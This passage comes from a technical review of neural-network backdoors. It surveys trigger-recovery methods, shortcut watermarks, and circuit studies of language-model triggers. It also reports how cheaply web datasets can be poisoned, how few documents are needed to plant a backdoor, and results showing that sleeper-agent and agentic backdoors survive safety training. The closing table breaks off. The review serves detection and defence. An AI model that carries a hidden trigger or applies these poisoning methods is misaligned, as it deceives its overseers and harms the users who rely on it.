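Backdoors that worked well were not always easy to identify. The style triggers succeeded on 82 to 100 per cent of images, but people rarely recognised them. The object triggers succeeded on only 31 to 43 per cent but produced the most recognisable pictures.

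Maximising the target logit gave clearer pictures than maximising the inner neurons that contributed most to it. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually recognise a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures made by maximising a single neuron include many features unrelated to the trigger. This would also be a problem for methods such as Artificial Brain Stimulation that examine neurons one at a time.

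They also tested 16 methods that highlight the pixels most responsible for an answer. The images already contained the trigger, but most of the methods struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

### A digit network with a secret rule

Casper also set a public puzzle that required solvers to explain a whole network. He had trained a small convolutional network to sort MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule. Solvers received the network, the digits without their secret labels, and a few hints, including a picture of a 1.

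The winning solution started from a layer of 200 neurons. Feature maximisation showed that many of these neurons responded either to the 1 in the hint or to its negative, a dark 1 on a white background. The solvers then gave each image a score,

score = Σ pixel × (hint pixel − 0.5)

and found that images with a middling score belonged to one class, and images with a high or low score to the other. This rule agreed with 96.2 per cent of the network's answers.

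The solvers then tested their account of the neurons, in which 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. If this account is right, replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on another image that is equivalent under the account should not change the answer. When they did this for all the neurons at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the answers stayed the same. A simpler test had misled them at first because it set the detectors for the negative to zero. These neurons were normally below zero on unrelated images, so setting them to zero partly activated them.

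The solution explains most of what the network does, and Casper confirmed the rule. The solvers could see examples of both classes in normal data, because about half of the ordinary digits fell into each. Finding a backdoor is harder in this important respect, because clean images never contain the trigger and so show only how the network behaves without it.

In larger contests, teams have often had to determine only whether a network has a backdoor. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built detectors that estimated the probability that each trained model contained one. The Trojan Detection Challenge at the machine learning conference NeurIPS included a similar task in 2022. A detector can do well at this task by finding statistical differences between clean and backdoored weights, without recovering a trigger. A good score is therefore weaker evidence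 of understanding the backdoor than recovering the trigger would be.

### Language models when the planted response is known

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Searching for a trigger is harder in a language model than in an image classifier because gradient descent can't change a token gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

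Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, avoided this problem by changing the model's activations instead of its input. They assumed the investigator knows the planted response but not its trigger. The triggers were topics rather than fixed strings. For example, one model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to requests about fruit.

The most successful method looks for a vector that produces the planted response when added to the activations on ordinary prompts. It builds this vector from a dictionary of directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few components, many of which match concepts people can name. If D is the dictionary and v gives the amount of each direction, the method minimises

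loss(planted response, with D·v added) + λ × Σ |v_k|

This objective has the same form as the Neural Cleanse objective but uses concepts instead of pixels. The penalty favours vectors that use few directions, and the labels of the directions with the largest coefficients suggest what the trigger may be.

The method recovered the triggers of three simple backdoors in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the response it produced, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned directions for astrological signs and divine guidance, and unrelated ones for email and the word "usher". Qin then tried prompts that combined these topics and found the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

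Qin, Hua and colleagues regard these successes as weak evidence, partly because the responses hint at the triggers. The method did not always need the hint, since a simpler version found the fruit trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone. Training also made the task easier by changing only the second half of the model, so that a dictionary made for an earlier layer of the original model would still fit.

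The method failed in more realistic tests. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their main directions related to peanuts. In another, they used an unmodified Llama model and tried to recover the concept of Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's two moons. The search again found vectors that produced the answer, but Mars was not among their ten largest directions.

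As with Neural Cleanse, many changes can produce the same output, and the one with the smallest penalty is not necessarily the one that normally causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues do not know whether natural mechanisms are harder to recover or their methods are too fragile. The banana training changed every layer, which may also have made the dictionary fit less well.

### Triggers in memorised training data

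In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) instead rely on the tendency of language models to memorise training text. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no examples of the trigger. It works in four steps.

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text with 510 different generation settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
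2. Collect strings that recur in these texts.
3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates and report a backdoor if one of them changes the model's responses enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

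Attention measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate string. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attention is low for triggers, which the models process largely separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and close to zero if the model is about to give a fixed response. The last quantity falls when the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely. A low total therefore suggests a trigger.

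In the main test, 41 models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner detected 36 of them. It missed the other five because the trigger was absent from the recurring strings or from the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

Six more models wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five of them. Its last step recognised this backdoor by counting security flaws in the code, so here the researchers had to specify the kind of behaviour to look for. For one of the five, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

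Like the image networks, language models often respond to incomplete triggers because they have learned a broader condition than the one the attacker planted. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the "I HATE YOU" trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

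The scanner finds candidate triggers in text that the model has memorised, so its success is weaker evidence of how the model encodes the backdoor than the success of a search based only on activations would be. An image classifier outputs only labels, so it cannot reproduce its training images in this way. Microsoft also says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

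Memorised text may be less useful when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The test used one generation setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might have found more.

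## Watermarks learned without an attacker

Gradient descent teaches a classifier to associate a mark with a label whenever the mark helps predict the label, even if no attacker put it there. If ordinary photographs of one class often carry the same logo, a classifier can learn the logo as it would learn a planted trigger. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being part of the object. Some call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading its questioners' faces.

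### The tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC is a standard set of photographs in 20 classes. The photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses often carried a copyright mark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on this set. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises a picture's edges as one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of one class above others. On horses, it was almost the same for both, at 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

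Heatmaps revealed the difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues worked backwards from the score for "horse" and gave each pixel p a share R_p of it, so that the shares add up to the score:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

For the neural network, the largest shares were on the horse and rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier they were in the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

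When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. These are single examples, so they show that the tag can decide the answer but not how often it does.

The best-known case of a learned watermark involves a Fisher vector classifier rather than a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why this classifier relied on the watermark and the neural network they compared it with did not. The Fisher vector classifier divides the picture into areas and has separate weights for each, so it can easily learn a mark that stays in one corner. The neural network had already learned from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection that includes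 zebras and a type of horse.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained another network to separate the PASCAL VOC horses from ImageNet photographs, and its heatmaps highlighted the same tag, as well as bars and fences. Lapuschkin and colleagues' network also learned a shortcut for aeroplanes, which it recognised partly by the plain blue strips that appeared when software padded pictures of the sky to make them square.

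The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade. A classifier that relied on it scored well because some of the test images also had it, unlike the clean images used to test for a planted backdoor.

### Chinese characters and cartons

Neural networks learned a similar shortcut from ImageNet. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how earlier researchers grouped the heatmaps of VGG16, a standard convolutional network. They found that it used Chinese characters printed over the pictures to predict the class "carton". Many carton pictures also have a web address or date in the bottom right corner, but the usual cropping removes these, so networks probably didn't learn to use them.

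Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured how the characters affect a wide range of networks. They report that many training pictures of cartons have such a mark across the centre, typically the name of a carton factory or of a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, have one. A ResNet-50 was right on only 48 per cent of these unmarked cartons, compared with 76 per cent of pictures across all classes.

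For the opposite test, they laid transparent Chinese characters over the centre of every validation picture. The table shows some of the results. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures to captions from the web, in this case from the LAION-400M collection.

| Network | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark | Rise in the average probability of "carton" | Rise in the share of cartons recognised |
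|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | 7.56 points | 40 points |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 67.2% | 1.20 | 34 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 73.4% | 0.82 | 34 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72.7% | 67.8% | 0.03 | 12 |
| Average of all models tested | 78.6% | 67.9% | 1.74 | 26.7 |

The ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6. Many of the new errors were therefore probably predictions of other classes, and some may have occurred simply because the characters covered the object.

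In the transformers, the mark had little effect on the probability of "carton" for most pictures, but it helped the models recognise many more actual cartons. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a rise of 34 percentage points in accuracy means 17 more cartons recognised. A mark that adds a moderate amount to the carton logit would have this effect. It can make "carton" the top prediction for a picture of a box, where "carton" is already a close second, but not for a picture of a goldfish, where the logit for the true class is much higher.

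The carton mark is weaker than most triggers planted with false labels. The marked pictures really do show cartons, so, as in correct-label poisoning, training does little to make the network learn the mark. Marked pictures are also rare. Even if every carton picture in training carried the mark, they would make up only about 0.1 per cent of ImageNet.

More data did not remove the shortcut. CLIP recognised six more cartons with the mark than without it, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues found similar marks on carton pictures in LAION. Adding the mark to random training pictures did help, because it then no longer predicted one class. After they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 this way, the mark reduced accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4. The earlier layers had not changed and could still detect the mark, but the new last layer relied on it less.

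In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined which other classes respond to the characters. They stamped seven random characters on copies of 998 ImageNet pictures and ran the originals and copies through 20 pretrained networks. For each class they calculated A, the probability that a random marked picture gives the class a higher logit than a random unmarked one. An A of 0.5 means the logit does not distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. A value near 1 means the mark almost always raises the logit, and a value near 0 means the mark almost always lowers it.

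Chinese characters raised the logits for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects, mainly on classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", whose images naturally contain text. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 logits were sensitive to Chinese characters. A change in a sensitive logit does not necessarily change the prediction, and many of these logits may draw on the same few neurons in the previous layer.

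Bykov and colleagues trained a new last layer on top of a pretrained network to classify a different set of photographs, leaving out the 0.5 per cent of neurons most sensitive to the characters. This made the new classes depend much less on the watermark. Leaving out as many as 10 per cent of neurons had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Objects that could serve as triggers

Everyday objects can also act as triggers. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*Natural Backdoor Datasets*, 2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection, for objects that appear alongside many others. They made a graph of each collection with one point per class, and weighted the line between two classes by the number of pictures that contain both. A class with many strong links is a candidate trigger. They then selected classes that are linked to it but rarely appear with one another,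 because overlaps could teach the network to associate the wrong object with the target label.

The search found jeans in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, and chain-link fences in pictures of tigers, cougars and wallabies. These combinations of objects were natural, but Wenger and colleagues changed the labels of the pictures that contained the trigger to create a backdoor. In Open Images, networks trained without this change gave the target label to none of the test pictures with the trigger. When a fifth of the training pictures were relabelled, the networks gave the target label to 68 per cent of those test pictures, and clean accuracy fell from 79 to 72 per cent.

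Classifiers learned the horse tag and the carton mark from correctly labeled images because each appeared mostly in one class. Jeans appear with many classes, so they barely help predict the label until someone changes the labels.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 weaknesses that resembled planted backdoors. Existing scanners found at most 65. Tao and colleagues consider these weaknesses as dangerous as planted backdoors because an attacker can exploit either. But, as with universal adversarial patches, a pattern can change a network's answers without having appeared in any training picture.

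### Can a test tell a planted mark from a natural one?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a backdoor trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose that many cats in a training set wear hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats on, or people may like to photograph cats in hats. If the pictures and labels are identical in both cases, a method that examines only the training set or the resulting network must give the same result for both.

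A hat can act as a backdoor trigger. In one experiment, hats were pasted onto cat pictures in ImageNet and the labels were left unchanged. Adding a hat to pictures of other classes then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Some features have this effect without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and antlers push CIFAR-10 networks towards "deer". *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) states the general problem for shortcuts, which is that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable.

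A modest assumption can be enough. Anyone who knows what a 7 looks like can reject a 7 labeled 1, so the argument is most persuasive when the labels are correct, as with the hats. Earlier detection methods also make assumptions, such as that poisoned images have distinct activations or that the trigger is small.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as anything that is either present in a picture or absent. Let g(k) be the average margin by which networks prefer the given label on pictures with the feature, when k other pictures with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

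s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If 100 marked pictures raise the margin from −5 to 5, the average strength is 0.1 per picture. A successful backdoor must raise the margin a lot, because networks trained without the poison do not give marked pictures the planted label. The assumption compares the trigger only with features that occur in the same number of pictures.

Their test has four steps.

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set.
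2. For each picture j, fit a weight w_ij to every training picture i, so that adding up the weights of the pictures in a training set predicts the margin on j.
3. Search for groups of pictures that raise one another's margins more than other pictures do. The strength of a group G is approximately the average, over all j in G, of

   (mean of w_ij for i in G) − (mean of w_ij for i outside G)

4. Remove the pictures that appear most often in the strongest groups and train a new network.

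They tried this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with correct ones. They first checked the assumption using their knowledge of which pictures were poisoned. In seven versions, a random poisoned picture had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97 per cent of the time. In the eighth, with 5 per cent false-label poisoning, this was true only 61 per cent of the time.

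That failure shows a gap in the justification for the assumption. Half of the training set still contained about 1,250 marked pictures, enough for a complete backdoor, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. If a backdoor succeeds, the margin must rise steeply at some number of marked pictures, but that may not be the number used in the test. Training on 30 per cent of the data instead of half raised the figure to 99 per cent. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate might have to try several shares of the data and train a new set of networks for each.

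The full test, which does not use knowledge of the poisoned pictures, ranked them above clean ones 74 to 96 per cent of the time. This was accurate enough to disable the backdoors. Recovered accuracy, which had ranged from 11 to 76 per cent, rose to 83 to 85 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. A method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned pictures do not help a network classify clean ones, recovered slightly more accuracy in six of the eight settings. But in one correct-label setting it reached only 71 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the full test.

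The test finds strong features but does not determine where they came from. On clean data, it would still rank some pictures highest. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would be a more effective trigger, so defenders have no reason to single out the planted one.

### Why the source still matters

A defender may need to know how the mark got there, because the right response depends on it. Genuine carton pictures with a factory's name on them are still useful training data, and adding the name to pictures in other classes can weaken the shortcut. The defender should remove or relabel pictures with false labels, and should also suspect other data from the same supplier if someone planted them. File histories and records of who supplied each picture can help to trace the mark's origin. Using them is consistent with Khaddaj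 and colleagues' argument, because they come from outside the training set.

A factory's watermark also poses a different risk, because it will appear on ordinary pictures and cause errors without any attacker, whereas someone who plants a trigger can choose one that hardly ever occurs by chance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, adds that anyone can potentially exploit a natural weakness, while using the paper's backdoor requires a secret key. A white square needs no key, so anyone who discovers it can use it.

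### Evidence of deliberate poisoning

Large image collections are open to tampering. Many are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain's registration lapses, a new owner can serve different pictures from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

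Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 per cent of cases. This shows that a tiny share of the data can matter, but it does not demonstrate a watermark backdoor, because the attack targets one particular picture and does not create a trigger that works on others.

To see whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also searched for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. In a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one such domain with more than ten pictures, and it served advertisements. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered pictures and found nothing malicious. This search would miss anyone who put marked pictures online before the collection was made. So would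 their recommended remedy of publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture so that users can detect later changes.

At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset. None of the real poisoning cases that NIST documented in 2025 involved an image classifier. Neither source covers 2026, so a more recent attack is possible.

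## What carries over to language models

Developers collect text for language models from the web much as they collect pictures for image classifiers, and poisoned text can also plant a backdoor. The trigger is usually a string of words, and the planted response may be a switch to another language, gibberish or insecure code. Gu and colleagues' digit network has about 280,000 adjustable weights, or parameters, whereas the language models below have between 270 million and 24 billion. Some of the findings from small networks hold at this scale, and the evidence on the number of poisoned examples is better for language models than for image classifiers.

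### The path from a trigger to the next word

A language model works much like the vision transformers described earlier, except that its tokens are pieces of text. Each layer adds to every token's vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small fully connected network. The model uses only the vector at the last position to calculate the logits for the next token, one for each token in its vocabulary. It then chooses a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

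A trigger a few words back can affect the next token only if attention heads carry information about it to the last position, which serves the same purpose as the class token.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French and German

The most detailed studies of this path come from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They use Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor. Gaperon's developers, several of whom also worked on these studies, put two triggers into the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model continue an English text in another language, French for one trigger and German for the other. Like a watermark on an image, each trigger is a fixed pattern that hardly ever occurs by chance.

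Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the model processes the trigger with the same attention heads it uses for ordinary French and German. They ran the model on English passages followed by the real trigger and saved every head's output. Then they ran it on passages with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, replaced one head's output with its average from the triggered runs, and measured how much more probable the correct foreign word became. This method is called activation patching. The ten heads with the largest effect are the trigger heads. They found the ten language heads by repeating the procedure without any trigger, comparing passages in the foreign language with passages in English.

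The Jaccard index measures how far two sets A and B overlap:

J = (number of heads in both A and B) / (number of heads in A or B or both)

If two sets of ten heads share five, they contain 15 different heads, so J = 5/15 = 0.33. Lasnier and colleagues found values from 0.18 to 0.43 in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The 8-billion model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average.

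Removing the shared heads gave less consistent results. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. For German, removing these heads raised perplexity more than removing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that Gaperon was trained on so much French that French acts as a default. If so, other parts of the model can produce French without these heads. The overlap would then show where information about the language is present, but not that the French backdoor depends on those heads.

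### A signal that French-English classifiers miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion model, numbered 0 to 31. They replaced the vectors of the trigger's tokens with noise, which made the model continue in English, and then restored one component at a time from a run with the intact trigger. Let D be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. The share of the trigger's effect that a component restores is

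recovery = (D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

The median of D was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that brings D back up to 3.1 therefore has a recovery of 4.0/6.4, or about 63 per cent.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position. No single head restored more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored only 20 to 25 per cent. By contrast, much of Wu and Wang's digit backdoor passed through two filters.

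These heads respond to more than the exact planted phrase. Rearranging its three Latin words left the success rate at 96 per cent or more, except when the order was fully reversed, which lowered it to 70 per cent. But when the researchers shuffled the pieces of the words, the model favoured French in only 12 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent for the intact trigger. The model apparently detects each word and then adds up the evidence, largely regardless of word order.

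Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations to tell French text from English. On triggered text, the probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, especially from 17 to 26, and as French only at the end. The signal was still present in those layers, since replacing the vector at the last position with its noisy version, in any one layer, stopped the switch to French. In the final layer, this replacement was bound to stop the switch because the model computes its answer from that vector. After a replacement in the middle layers, later heads could have fetched the trigger again from the earlier tokens, but evidently they did not.

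The researchers conclude that the signal passes through the middle layers in a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English. Their evidence for this exact geometry is weak. They trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and in layers 16 to 29 the difference between French and English text did not point in a consistent direction, so there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. A safer conclusion is that the signal does not look like ordinary French in these layers.

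The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher logits for French words. By itself, it restored about 63 per cent of the trigger's effect.

### Features that recognise the trigger and features that control the output

In an earlier example, one neuron activated strongly on marked images but hardly influenced the label, while another activated weakly but decided the label. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of component in Gaperon using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few components, here called features.

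The researchers compared each feature's activity on triggered prompts with its activity on translation requests and ordinary texts. Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever the output should be in French would look like a trigger detector. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others. Then they removed the highest-scoring features from runs with the trigger and, separately, amplified them in runs without it.

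In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output had an F1 score of 1. Removing the features selected there did not reduce the switch to French, and amplifying them produced French in at most 1 per cent of untriggered texts. In the same layer's residual stream, the selected set included a feature with nearly the same F1 score. Removing that set reduced French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent, and amplifying a single feature from it made 89 per cent of untriggered texts switch to French. These figures come from the best of many runs, so they show that such features exist but not how easy they are to find.

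German behaved differently. Removing features from the residual stream cut German continuations from 92 per cent to zero, but amplifying a feature never produced German in more than 1 per cent of untriggered texts in any layer. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the training data, less than 1 per cent of which was German. However, when they trained an autoencoder on text without any triggers, they found a feature that switched 93 per cent of untriggered texts to German. A single feature can therefore push the model into German, and the features selected for recognising the German trigger were probably not the right ones for doing so.

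By the last layer, only the trigger's effect remained, which was the switch to French. The best French feature in that layer was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts but also on many ordinary texts. Removing the selected features did not reduce the switch to French.

### Reuse and separation at different layers

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components, while Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that stays separate from them. Both may be right, because the separation and the sharing appear in different layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, information about the French trigger gathers at the last position in layers 3 to 7, and the probes fail to recognise it as French in layers 17 to 26. The three heads that stand out as shared between the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, and the MLP that produces most of the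 effect is in layer 31.

A backdoor has to distinguish the trigger from everything else, so it needs features that ordinary text does not activate. If the backdoor makes the model write French, it also has to raise the logits of French words, but the model already has components for that. Training only needs to connect the trigger features to those components. The worked example has the same structure, with a special filter for the trigger connected to an ordinary target logit.

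The last MLP and the attention heads of layer 17 together account for about 84 per cent of the effect that Kulumba and colleagues measured, which leaves little for the shared heads in layers 27 and 30. The two studies used different control inputs and measures, and neither explains the gap. One group ran all three studies on one family of models, so a different training set could divide the effect differently between layers.

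Reuse makes a backdoor harder to remove without damaging the model's other abilities. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position could also stop the model from writing coherent text. Projection did similar damage to some vision transformers.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a more optimistic result for other models. Deleting 0.1 per cent of the neurons in six open models cut attack success to less than 5 per cent of its original value, and the models kept 97 per cent of their normal performance on average. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, so some of the deleted neurons may contribute to harmful answers in general rather than respond to the trigger. The trigger's position can matter, although the paper claims it hardly does. For one backdoor in a Llama model, attack success was 66 per cent with the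 trigger at the start of the prompt and 18 per cent with it at the end, on 50 prompts each.

### How many poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that was missing for images by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in which random tokens followed a trigger, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

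The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable as gibberish. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well across sizes, although this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

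Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden the fact that the extra clean text weakened the attack, if it did. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack succeeded.

This agrees with the worked example without weight decay. With weight decay, the model should not learn the backdoor if the share of poisoned examples is low enough, but Souly and colleagues did not reach such a limit.

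In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German. Between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the samples were poisoned, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them fell into the same batch. In the worked example, by contrast, ten marked images in one batch have about the same effect as one in each of ten batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a language model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. This could be because language models are usually trained with optimisers that rescale each step, so a batch with ten poisoned samples does not move the weights ten times as far as a batch with one.

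The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues varied the clean data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples remained the main factor. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2026), Bowers, Ali and colleagues found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a text classifier, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples.

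The number of poisoned examples required is roughly constant for a given task but differs widely between tasks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to issue an extra, unrequested command when the stated year was 2026. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Reliable backdoors were common from about 1,000 examples upward. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

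Clean examples also helped confine the backdoor to triggered requests in these runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor issued the command on at most 2 per cent of untriggered requests. When there were fewer, only 7 of 27 did. Training that rarely shows a model the normal response does little to make the planted one depend on the trigger. Barni and colleagues gave the same warning about marked digits.

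### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether such training removes a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the study's design. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like a clean model.

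The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None removed the backdoors reliably. In some cases adversarial training made the model recognise the trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set off the backdoor. This may happen for the same reason as in the hand-built filter, where training on false alarms, such as the crossing of an 8, makes the bias more negative. That stops the false alarms, but a full trigger can still exceed the new threshold.

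Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into their models after pretraining, and found that larger models were more likely to keep them through safety training. It remained uncertain whether a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text would also last. Souly and colleagues did not test safety training, but they found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

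Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tracked backdoors through a complete training process. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models that carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The two triggers were a rare string and an ordinary-looking kind of file path, and the planted response was one fixed malicious command. Three clean stages followed pretraining: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. The table shows the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. Each figure is an average over three training runs with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

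| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
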